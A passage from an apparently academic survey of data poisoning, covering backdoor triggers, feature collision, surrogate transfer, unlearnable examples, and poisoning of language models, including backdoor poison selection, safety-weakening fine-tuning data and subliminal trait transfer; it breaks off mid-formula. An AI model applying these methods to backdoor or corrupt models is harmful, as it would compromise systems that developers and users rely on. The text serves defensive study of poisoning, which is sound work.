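| Trigger | Poisons and success on DeepID | Poisons and success on VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| One particular face | 5 poisons, 100% | 5 poisons, 100% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 230 poisons, 96% | 1,154 poisons, 93% |
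| Faint random noise | 115 poisons, 97% | 11 poisons, nearly 100% |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 poisons, about 90% | 230 poisons, 93% |

Every trigger worked on both victims, which is good evidence that the rule doesn't depend on knowing the model. The number of poisons needed varies with the model, but neither model always needs more. The Hello Kitty trigger needed several times as many poisons on VGG-Face as on DeepID, while the noise trigger needed far fewer. An attacker who can't inspect the victim doesn't know which case applies, and would have to send the larger number to be safe.

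The choice of trigger made an even bigger difference. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses in faintly so that people wouldn't notice them. With 57 poisons, purple sunglasses still gave a success rate above 90% on DeepID, while large black-framed glasses gave 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair of glasses they tried gave a success rate above 90%.

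The claim that this attacker knows nothing about the training data needs some qualification. The poisons came from the same collection as the victim's images, with the same cropping and alignment, and perhaps even from the same videos. The attacker also knew that the model had a label for the person they wanted to impersonate, and could assign that label to their own pictures. The budget was larger than it looks, too. Fifty-seven images are a tiny part of 600,000, but the average person in the collection has fewer than 500, so the poisons would make up at least a tenth of the images labeled with an average target's name. The attack's success probably depends on this share within one class, as it does in the midpoint classifier.

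### What a simple rule costs the attacker

A trigger seems to work even when the attacker knows little about the model because almost any capable model can learn a simple association like "this pattern means that label". The clean data don't contradict it. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put their trigger was always dark in genuine digits, so the network saw a bright pixel there only in the stamped images. Some filters in its first layer came to respond specifically to the trigger. A randomly flipped label is just as easy to produce, but it contradicts many correctly labeled examples that look much the same. That may be why deep networks learn triggers so readily and are often little affected by flipped labels, although neither *BadNets* nor Lu and colleagues' study tests this explanation directly.

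How much an attacker needs to know depends on the goal as well as the method. Demontis and colleagues point out that poisons that transfer to an unknown model are much harder to make for availability attacks, which aim to ruin a model's accuracy, than for targeted or backdoor attacks, because the latter have to change only a few predictions. A high success rate for a backdoor is therefore no reason to expect that an attacker who knows equally little could succeed with an availability attack.

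Attacks that need less knowledge usually have other drawbacks for the attacker. Both Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mislabel all their poisons, so a curator who compares faces with names could catch them. Chen and colleagues imagine an insider on the data collection team who can get around that check. Their outlier filter, which discarded the 5% of images furthest from the average, caught none of the poisons they tested it on.

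Triggers are also less reliable when worn on a real face than when pasted into an image. Chen and colleagues photographed five people wearing real glasses from five angles and tested each person on a model trained without photographs of them. With sunglasses, two of the five fooled the model in every photograph after 40 poisons, but the other three still failed in some photographs after 200. Reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

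Simple rules often need more poisons too, as the mislabeled digit did against the support vector machine, but the five noisy photographs are a clear exception. The survey by Cinà and colleagues describes a trade-off in which fixed triggers take less computation, but optimized poisons can be more effective and harder to notice. Some optimized methods, such as feature collision and gradient matching, need neither a wrong label nor a trigger, though these two do need a model to compute the poisons. Feature collision makes a poison resemble the target in the model's internal features, and gradient matching makes poisons push the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

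The table lists what each method takes as input, whether or not the attacker in the original experiment knew more.

| Method | Data the attacker needs | Model knowledge the attacker needs | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level attack on a support vector machine (Biggio and colleagues) | Training set or surrogate, plus validation examples | Learning algorithm and regularization; the attacker computes the weights | A wrong label |
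| Two-level attack on a neural network (Lu and colleagues) | Training set or surrogate, plus validation examples | Architecture and training procedure; the attacker simulates the weights | A larger calculation |
| Gradient matching | Clean examples and the target input | Architecture and weights of a victim or surrogate | None at test time |
| Feature collision | Examples to alter and the target input | Feature extractor of a victim or surrogate | None at test time |
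| BetaPoisoning (Cinà and colleagues) | Similar examples | Only that the victim is linear | Wrong labels, large budget |
| Random label flips | Any suitable examples | None | Wrong labels |
| Stamped trigger (Gu and colleagues) | Any suitable examples | None | Wrong labels, trigger at test time |
| One-face backdoor (Chen and colleagues) | One photograph | None | Wrong labels, that face at test time |

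"None" means that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but still needs some knowledge of the rest of the system. Someone who stamps a trigger on photographs has to know that the victim's system processes photographs, that its preprocessing won't crop out the trigger, and that it uses the label they want.

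## When the victim starts from a public checkpoint

If the company in the marketplace example fine-tunes only the last layer of its public checkpoint, the seller already has almost all of next month's model.

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that picks a class from them. Developers with few labeled examples often download a public feature extractor, freeze it (keep its weights unchanged), and train only a new last layer. The attacker can download the same extractor, which holds nearly all of the network's weights, so an attack on the resulting model is close to white-box even if the developers consider it secret.

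### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the extractor but none of the victim's training data. Suppose this attacker wants a model that tells dogs from fish to call one particular fish a dog. They take the photograph of the fish, which is the target t, and an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b. They then look for a picture x that minimizes

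‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f is the feature extractor. The first term is the distance between the features of x and those of the fish. The second measures how far the pixels of x are from the dog's, and β sets how much that counts. The search starts from the dog and alternates between two steps. One changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's, and the other pulls the pixels part of the way back toward the dog. The result looks like the dog but has nearly the same features as the fish. A labeler who sees it in the training set will correctly mark it "dog".

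The attacker doesn't need to know the last layer. Suppose it gives each picture the score w · f(x) + c and calls the picture a dog if the score is positive. Training determines w and c. Whatever they are, the scores of the poison p and the target differ by

w · (f(p) − f(t)),

which is never larger than ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖. If ‖w‖ is 0.5 and the two sets of features are 2 apart, the scores differ by at most 1. So if training gives the poison a score of 3, the fish scores at least 2 and the model calls it a dog. The clean examples and the random seed matter only if they stop the model from fitting the poison.

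Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They retrained its last layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image, and repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was still 100% when they limited the change to each pixel to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

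They also say that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, however odd. With more examples than weights, the trained model may misclassify the poison itself, and then the attack fails. The marketplace has 40,000 photographs, so the seller couldn't count on one poison being enough even if the company froze the extractor.

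### When training changes every layer

The argument about scores assumes that f stays the same. If training can change f, it can also fit the poison by making the poison's features more like those of other dogs.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen in a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pretrained weights and retrained every layer. They altered one frog image to make the network classify a particular airplane as a frog, but the attack failed. The poison exploited a flaw in the feature extractor, and training on the poison with its correct label fixed that flaw by changing the early layers. The poison's features moved back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the airplanes.

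To overcome this, they made 50 poisons from 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the poisons from the target, and often moved the target's features along with theirs. About 60% of attacks that tried to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. When the goal was to get an airplane classified as a frog, the rate was 53% on randomly chosen airplanes and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean model was least sure about. In a separate test on one airplane, the attack failed when the researchers left out the blending, the feature collision or the variety of base images.

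Fifty poisons are only about 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images, but the attacker knew the starting weights, and some of the frogs with airplanes blended into them did not look clean. The two experiments also used different networks, images and amounts of data, so the difference between 100% and 60% doesn't isolate the effect of retraining more layers. The movement of the features is better evidence because it shows directly how retraining defeats a single poison.

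The difference between ordinary and uncertain airplanes also shows that an average success rate can hide large differences between individual attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on airplane pictures against models trained from scratch. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight repetitions and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

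### Attacks on overall accuracy

A frozen extractor gives less help to an attacker who wants to lower the model's accuracy in general. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, gave their attacker the training data, the extractor's weights and the training procedure. One of their methods, gradient canceling, first picks a set of bad weights ŵ for the last layer. It then looks for poisons whose pull on those weights exactly cancels the pull of the clean data:

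∇T(clean data; ŵ) + ∇T(poisons; ŵ) = 0,

where T is again the training loss. Training can then settle on ŵ.

In another method, feature matching, the attacker first computes harmful features and then searches for images that have them, much as in feature collision. The table shows how far accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when the attacker added 1,500 poisons, equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Attack | Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-10 (89.7% without poison) | Extractor pretrained on ImageNet (93.0% without poison) |
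|---|---|---|
| Harmful features inserted directly, without pictures | 36.6 points | 43.0 points |
| Gradient canceling, any pixel values | 29.5 points | 39.4 points |
| Gradient canceling, pictures close to real ones | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Feature matching | 6.3 points | 21.5 points |
| Feature matching, after removal of abnormal pictures | Not tested | 7.2 points |

The most damaging pictures looked like noise, with pixel values about 100 to 290 times larger than normal, so even a simple filter would catch them. The attacker knew enough but had difficulty finding ordinary-looking pictures with the right features. Feature collision is probably easier because the features it has to match come from a real photograph, the target.

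Freezing the extractor leaves a model open to one clean-label poison, but it can make the model's overall accuracy harder to reduce. Lu and colleagues also tested unlearnable examples, an attack that slightly alters every training image. The earlier paper that introduced the attack reported that it lowered the accuracy of a model trained from scratch by 74.8 points. Lu and colleagues measured a loss of 26.4 points when training started from the extractor pretrained on CIFAR-10 and changed every layer, and 7.6 points when that extractor stayed frozen.

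### Poisons built on open language and vision models

Attackers can use open weights in the same way against newer kinds of model. *Shadowcast* (2024) attacks models that take both images and text by minimizing almost the same feature distance, using the model's image encoder.

Attackers can also rehearse on language models. In *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model LLaMA-3-8B many times with the same clean data, trigger and number of poisons. They changed only which examples carried the trigger, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Their method trains a small model on a few hundred such runs to predict which sets of poisons will work, then tries out the most promising ones. Its success rate was on average 30 percentage points higher than that of the best methods that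 rate each example separately. Each rehearsal used the victim's clean data, so the results apply to an attacker who knows more than one who has only downloaded the checkpoint.

The exact checkpoint may matter little for some attack goals. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) used Llama2-7B-Chat to build training examples that weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on only these examples raised that model's harmfulness score from 1.13 to 3.58. The same examples raised the score of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 1.28 to 4.09.

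### Subliminal learning

A shared checkpoint seems to matter a great deal for an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal. They then collected text from it and removed every explicit reference to the animal. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on that text, it still acquired the preference, even if the text was only sequences of numbers. An attacker could in principle fine-tune a copy of the victim's checkpoint to have some trait and publish harmless-looking data that the copy generates.

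The theoretical argument follows a single step of training. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher takes one small step d which strengthens the trait. Its output on some unrelated input then changes by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on that input. Under squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size η moves its weights by

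ηJᵀJd.

The product of this step with the teacher's is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. If the teacher's step followed the gradient that strengthens the trait, the student's step can't weaken the trait, at least to a first approximation. This is true whatever the input is.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the trait depends only on a, and the output on the unrelated input is 2a + b. The teacher starts with both weights at 0 and moves a to 0.1, so its output rises to 0.2. The output of a student that also starts at 0 is too low, so one step with η = 0.1 takes it to a = 0.04 and b = 0.02. Another student starts at a = 0 and b = 0.5. Its output of 0.5 is too high, so the same procedure takes a to −0.06, away from the trait.

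The argument doesn't guarantee that the two directions stay aligned over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether they do by repeating a small experiment of Cloud and colleagues 100 times. The teacher is a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to read handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

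The student's training included no digits, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The student's training direction agreed with the direction that improves digit reading in 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the agreeing part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence for the explanation in this small network.

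Language models may work differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal numbers. The same study found that fixed shifts alone could not reproduce the digit result.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary for it. Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions. They trained student models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table covers Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. "Starting weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, so only the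 first row describes a student that starts from the teacher's own checkpoint.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
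| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared checkpoint, but it is usually much weaker. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A poisoner who can only publish text doesn't give the victim those probabilities, so the table is the better guide to that attack.

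These experiments don't yet demonstrate a practical poisoning attack. The students trained only on the teacher's output, while a poisoner usually controls a small share of the training data. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

### What a defender can change

Keeping the base model secret helps only until the attacker can identify it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers with those of possible parents. Between 90% and 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. *Stemma* (2026) needs only generated text from the suspect model and next-token scores from the possible parent, which anyone can compute if the weights are open. Secrecy helps most before a developer's first release, when the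 attacker has no earlier version to test. The marketplace's classifier would probably be harder to identify, because it answers only "allowed" or "prohibited".

Openness about the base model also helps defenders. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that users can detect a tampered copy by comparing the downloaded model's hash, a short code computed from the file, with the original's. Some tools for detecting poisoning also need access to the weights.

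If the victim retrains more layers, feature collision is no longer almost certain to succeed, and the attacker has to use more poisons or more visible ones. But retraining more layers needs more labeled data to work well, and the unlearnable-example results suggest that it can let an attacker who can alter the whole training set do more damage.

If the checkpoint is private, the attacker has to compute features on a surrogate extractor, and Xu and colleagues note that targeted attacks built on surrogates lose much of their success. Keeping the checkpoint private may not help much if the developer made it by lightly fine-tuning a public one, since its features may have barely changed. Tang and colleagues found that traits also passed between checkpoints saved at different points in one pretraining run, sometimes more strongly than between a teacher and student from the same point.

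Keeping weights private also protects a model less if outsiders can pay to fine-tune it. Muhamed and colleagues ran their search on Kimi-K2.5 through a fine-tuning service, without using its weights. Some attacks, such as the one in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), don't depend on a shared checkpoint and work across model families.

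## Why a poison built on one model can work on another

If the victim doesn't start from a checkpoint that the attacker can download, the attacker has to build the poison on a surrogate with different weights. Demontis and colleagues compare the surrogate's gradient with the victim's to explain when this can work. Some poisons transfer instead because they contain patterns so easy to learn that almost any network picks them up.

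### The gain from a small change

Take an availability attack with a single poison, which starts as a mislabeled example x. As before, V is the trained victim's loss on clean validation examples. Let g be the gradient of V with respect to the poison, which takes the whole training run into account. If the attacker changes the poison by a small amount δ, then to a first approximation

V(x + δ) ≈ V(x) + δ · g.

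Suppose the attacker can move the poison by a distance of at most ε. Someone who knows g does best by stepping the full distance along it, which raises V by ε‖g‖. Someone with only a surrogate computes its gradient ĝ and steps along that instead:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖.

The victim's loss then rises by about

ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Since a cosine is never more than 1, the surrogate attack can gain at most ε‖g‖, the same as the white-box attack.

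For example, let the poison have two features, with g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1. The length of g is 5, so the white-box gain is 0.5.

| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rise in the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, so (8, 6) would also give 0.48. If the cosine is negative, the attacker's change helps the victim.

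With images, the limit often applies to each pixel separately. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient there. A surrogate gradient of (4, 3) has both signs right, so the victim's loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, as much as in the white-box attack. A surrogate gradient of (4, −3) has the second sign wrong, so the loss changes by 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.1. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter, especially for the pixels that affect the victim most.

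The formula covers only the gain from altering the poison. A mislabeled example may do some harm before the attacker alters it, and that harm doesn't depend on a surrogate.

### What transfer depends on

Demontis and colleagues derive three measures from this argument: the size of the victim's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

The size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖, limits what any small change can achieve, however good the surrogate is. Strong regularization tends to make this gradient smaller because the model learns a smoother function. In a support vector machine, for instance, the gradient is proportional to the influence training gives the poison, which can be larger when regularization is weak. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

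With the midpoint classifier, the attack failed on the larger dataset because of gradient size alone: the victim's gradient was half the size of the surrogate's. Alignment is perfect in this example, since there is only one number to change and increasing it is the right direction for both models.

Gradient alignment is cos θ, the share of the white-box gain that the surrogate attack keeps. When there are many features, chance alignment is close to zero. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about ±1/√784, or ±0.036. An alignment of 0.3 would therefore be far better than chance, although the attack would lose 70% of its white-box gain.

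The third measure, which is not in the formula, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different samples from the same distribution. A model with high variance tends to have an irregular loss with many local peaks, whose positions shift from one sample to the next, so the attacker may climb to a peak that the victim's loss doesn't have.

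### Poisons from eight surrogates

Demontis and colleagues tested this account on poisoning by training classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each training set had 500 digits. The attacker used another 1,000 digits for validation, and the researchers measured the victim's error on a separate 1,000. The attacker added up to 125 poisons, making up to 20% of the enlarged training set. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

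The surrogates were linear support vector machines, support vector machines with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers (another kind of linear model), each in a strongly and a weakly regularized version. The victims were the same eight models plus random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and several small neural networks. Random forests couldn't serve as surrogates because they have no gradient for the attack to follow. Demontis and colleagues also left out neural networks because they considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem.

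In white-box attacks, the weakly regularized version of each model was more vulnerable than the strongly regularized one, as expected from the argument about gradient size. In transfer attacks, surrogates generally worked best when their regularization matched the victim's, because the two models' gradients tended to align better. The exceptions were strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear victims.

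In evasion attacks, by contrast, strongly regularized surrogates worked best on average, and models with more variable losses made worse surrogates. Variability mattered less in poisoning, and among the support vector machines, a surrogate with a more variable loss even transferred better. Demontis and colleagues explain that the poisoning loss is fairly stable for most classifiers, which makes alignment more important. Their results therefore give little support to the third measure for poisoning.

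Alignment did better. It correlated with how similar the surrogate's poisons were to the white-box ones, and with the ratio of the victim's error under the surrogate attack to its error under the white-box attack.

For some pairs of models this ratio was above 1, so the surrogate attack did more damage than the white-box attack. This is impossible under the linear formula, but a real attack takes many steps uphill and can get stuck on a small local peak of the victim's loss. A smoother surrogate may not have that peak, so the search continues and can reach a point that is worse for the victim. A white-box experiment therefore gives an upper bound on the damage only if the attacker's search finds the best poison, which gradient methods don't guarantee.

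Random forests were quite robust to these poisons, and so were neural networks when the poisons came from strongly regularized linear surrogates. Those surrogates produced visibly distorted digits, and Demontis and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can fit such outliers without changing its predictions on other inputs. However, no one had designed an attack for the forests, so they may have seemed robust only because there was no suitable surrogate.

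Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using 300 images each for training, validation and testing. The classifier had to distinguish one person from five others. The main findings held, but strongly and weakly regularized surrogates no longer differed significantly in how well their poisons transferred on average. They think the small training sets are probably the reason.

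Demontis and colleagues may have favored the attacker in their poisoning experiments by training the surrogates on the victim's data. In the evasion experiments, they gave the surrogates a separate set of training digits, but they don't mention a separate set for poisoning. The poisoning results are therefore better evidence about an attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm than about one who also lacks the victim's data.

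### Where the argument weakens

All eight surrogates were simple models with a single best solution. The results may not carry over to deep networks, which don't have one.

The formula also describes only a small step. In these experiments the search typically took about a hundred steps, and the final poisons built on strongly regularized models looked quite different from the original digits. By then the two models' gradients may have changed direction and may no longer be aligned, even if they were at the start.

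Several poisons can also interact. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set of poisons as a sum of individual effects plus terms for pairs and larger groups. A method that scores each poison separately keeps only the individual effects. Those effects don't add up even in the midpoint classifier, where the first poison at 12 moves the threshold by 0.6 and the second by only 0.49. Muhamed and colleagues found that optimizing the sum of these separate scores too aggressively can reduce the attack's real success.

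The biggest difficulty for an outsider is that measuring alignment requires the victim's gradient. Researchers who have both models can use alignment to explain why a poison transferred, but an outsider can't use it to predict whether the next one will. Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to find out how strongly the victim is regularized, and they cite a technique for estimating this. But a poisoner would normally need an earlier version of the victim to apply the technique to.

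Alignment has not always predicted transfer, either. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared alignment with the damage from evasion attacks transferred between classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.20, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.70). The attacks affected some victims whose alignment with the surrogate was no better than random. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the paper tested few pairs of models and attributes the result to a problem with its surrogate. But it does show that a poor surrogate can make the measure uninformative.

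### Newer theory and larger models

More recent theory keeps the basic idea but compares whole groups of models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound for evasion attacks. The bound implies that an attack should transfer if it works well on the surrogates, it still works after small changes to the altered input, and the surrogates resemble the possible victims closely enough. The condition about small changes is similar to Demontis and colleagues' concern about variable losses. Resemblance plays much the same role as alignment, and an attacker who doesn't know what the victims are like can't measure either one.

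*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) proves a bound on a poisoned victim model's errors on clean inputs. The bound includes a limit η on how far the victim's outputs can differ from the surrogate's, and η can be 0 if the two models are the same. This helps to explain why a backdoored model might still seem normal, but it doesn't by itself show that the backdoor will work. Zhao and colleagues list transfer between models among the problems that still need research.

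There is better evidence that small and large models respond to training data in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Datasets that gave small models lower losses usually did the same for large models. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small ones used 175 times less computation. Models trained with 370 times less computation still predicted the large models' losses well on four tests, but not on the other two, which tested question answering.

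This supports testing an attack on a small surrogate first, but choosing between whole datasets isn't the same as adding a few poisoned examples. The agreement was also less reliable for individual test questions, which matter more to an attacker with one target.

Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers to study a question closer to the poisoner's problem. They estimated how much each training example affects a model's loss, added up the estimates for a set of examples, and checked whether the totals predicted the large model's actual losses. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was only about 0.21 when the estimates came from the large model itself, and at least 0.19 when they came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. Using a smaller surrogate therefore made already poor predictions only slightly worse. The researchers attribute the low correlations mainly to the estimation methods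 and to randomness in training.

Optimized poisons can also transfer between language models of different sizes. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested every pairing of models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that poisons transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than from smaller to larger.

### Shortcuts that many networks learn

Gradient alignment doesn't explain why some poisons built without a surrogate work on many architectures. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied unlearnable examples, attacks that slightly alter every training image. Some of these attacks simulate training, others make the images as easy as possible to fit, and others use methods from evasion attacks, but all of them reduce accuracy on clean images.

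Yu and colleagues separated the alterations from the images and gave each the label of its image. A linear model correctly classified between 91.5% and 100% of the alterations, depending on the attack, but only 49.9% of the original CIFAR-10 training images. Yu and colleagues concluded that the alterations act as a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in training but is missing from normal test images. A network that relies on this shortcut can fit the training data without learning what the objects in the images look like.

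This finding alone didn't show that the shortcuts cause the damage, so Yu and colleagues made some without using a model or any images. They chose a different random center for each class and drew random points around it. Next they turned every number in a point into a patch of 8 × 8 equal pixels, scaled the result down until it was hard to see, and added it to an image of the corresponding class. These are the accuracies on clean test images after training:

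| Network | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, with synthetic noise | 100 ImageNet classes, normal | 100 ImageNet classes, with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 79.1% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 79.7% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 14.9% | 82.4% | 10.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.0% | 10.6% | 82.9% | 14.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The noise took less than three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for two of the optimized attacks. On ResNet-18, it did more damage than most of the optimized attacks.

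This kind of transfer only requires the victim models to share a tendency to use simple patterns. The attack uses no surrogate, so the victim doesn't have to match one. The attacker still needs some knowledge of the training process, though. When Yu and colleagues left out the patches and generated each pixel's noise separately, ordinary random crops and flips defeated the attack.

### Tests of the shortcut explanation

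Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested the explanation by trying to remove the shortcut. They trained a linear model on the poisoned images, found the directions it relied on, and deleted them from every image. Then they trained a ResNet-18 on what was left.

| Training images | Linear model's accuracy on the alterations alone | Network's accuracy before removal | Network's accuracy after removal |
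|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 100% | 26% | 88% |
| NTGA, an attack that approximates training | 100% | 41% | 82% |
| Alterations made with evasion methods | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Autoregressive patterns, made by a fixed rule | 40% | 14% | 13% |

In the first two rows, accuracy recovered after the linear directions were removed, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused the damage. Removal hardly helped against the evasion-style alterations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that the linear model has to learn from complete images, where it can't always pick out the alterations.

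The autoregressive patterns show that poisons of this kind don't need a linear shortcut. A linear model classifies the patterns less accurately than it does clean images (40% against 54%), yet they ruin the network's accuracy. A small convolutional network can still separate them, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may be a better description than "linear". But what counts as simple could depend on the architecture, which would make it harder to predict whether a poison will work on an unfamiliar one.

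They also found that networks learn more than the shortcut. After training on the evasion-style alterations, they kept the feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 36% for an extractor with random weights. With some other poisons, the network learned useful features in the first few epochs and lost them later, so networks don't always learn the shortcut first.

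Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. If these poisons worked only through a linear shortcut, they should badly affect linear classifiers. But linear classifiers trained on them kept more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks fell to about 10%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because linear classifiers also do poorly on clean CIFAR-10 images and so have less accuracy to lose.

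Zhu and colleagues propose that the poisons work by reducing mutual information, which here measures how much a network's features for clean images reveal about its features for the poisoned versions. Attacks that reduced it more also tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. An attack designed to reduce it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. Mutual information may describe the damage better than linear separability does, but it doesn't fully explain transfer, because the features belong to a particular network and an attacker would still have to estimate them on a surrogate.

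Even so, *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* remains influential. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) calls that paper's explanation the predominant one, but proposes another based on the shape of the loss. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds poisons using only linear classifiers.

An attacker who uses shortcuts may not need to know the model's architecture, but usually has to poison a very large share of the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.4%. Adding the other half, poisoned with synthetic noise, gave 92.9%, so the poisoned images did no harm. The clean images probably forced the network to learn real features, since the shortcut couldn't classify them. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an exception. Its poisons are designed to raise the lowest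 error that any classifier could achieve on the data, and adding them to a clean half of the dataset reduced accuracy from about 91% to 70%.

An attacker who controls every example of one class needs a much smaller share of the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues poisoned a single CIFAR-10 class, and accuracy on that class fell to 2.7% while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.7%. They also poisoned all the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The network recognized those 50 people only 13.6% of the time, compared with more than 80% for everyone else.

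## Surrogates and ensembles against unknown architectures

Shortcuts work on many architectures, but the attacker usually has to alter most of the training set. An attacker who can place only a few images and wants to cause one particular mistake generally needs an optimized poison, and a poison optimized on one network tends to exploit that network's quirks. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried several ways to make optimized poisons work on other image classifiers. Most of these methods optimize the poison against an ensemble, a set of surrogates used at the same time.

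### Surrounding the target

In feature collision, the attacker gives a poison almost the same features as the target. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that this often fails on an unknown feature extractor, because two pictures with similar features in one network may have very different features in another. Requiring the poison to collide with the target in many surrogates at once also makes it look like the target. When they tried this on pictures of hooks with a fish as the target, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

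The Convex Polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, and none of them has to be close to the target. Suppose the victim's last layer gives every poison a positive score for "ship", and the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Because the last layer is linear, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, so it is also positive. The same argument works with ten classes: if every poison scores higher for "ship" than for any other class, so does the target.

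Since the attacker doesn't have the victim's extractor, they look for poisons p₁ to pₖ that surround the target t in every surrogate:

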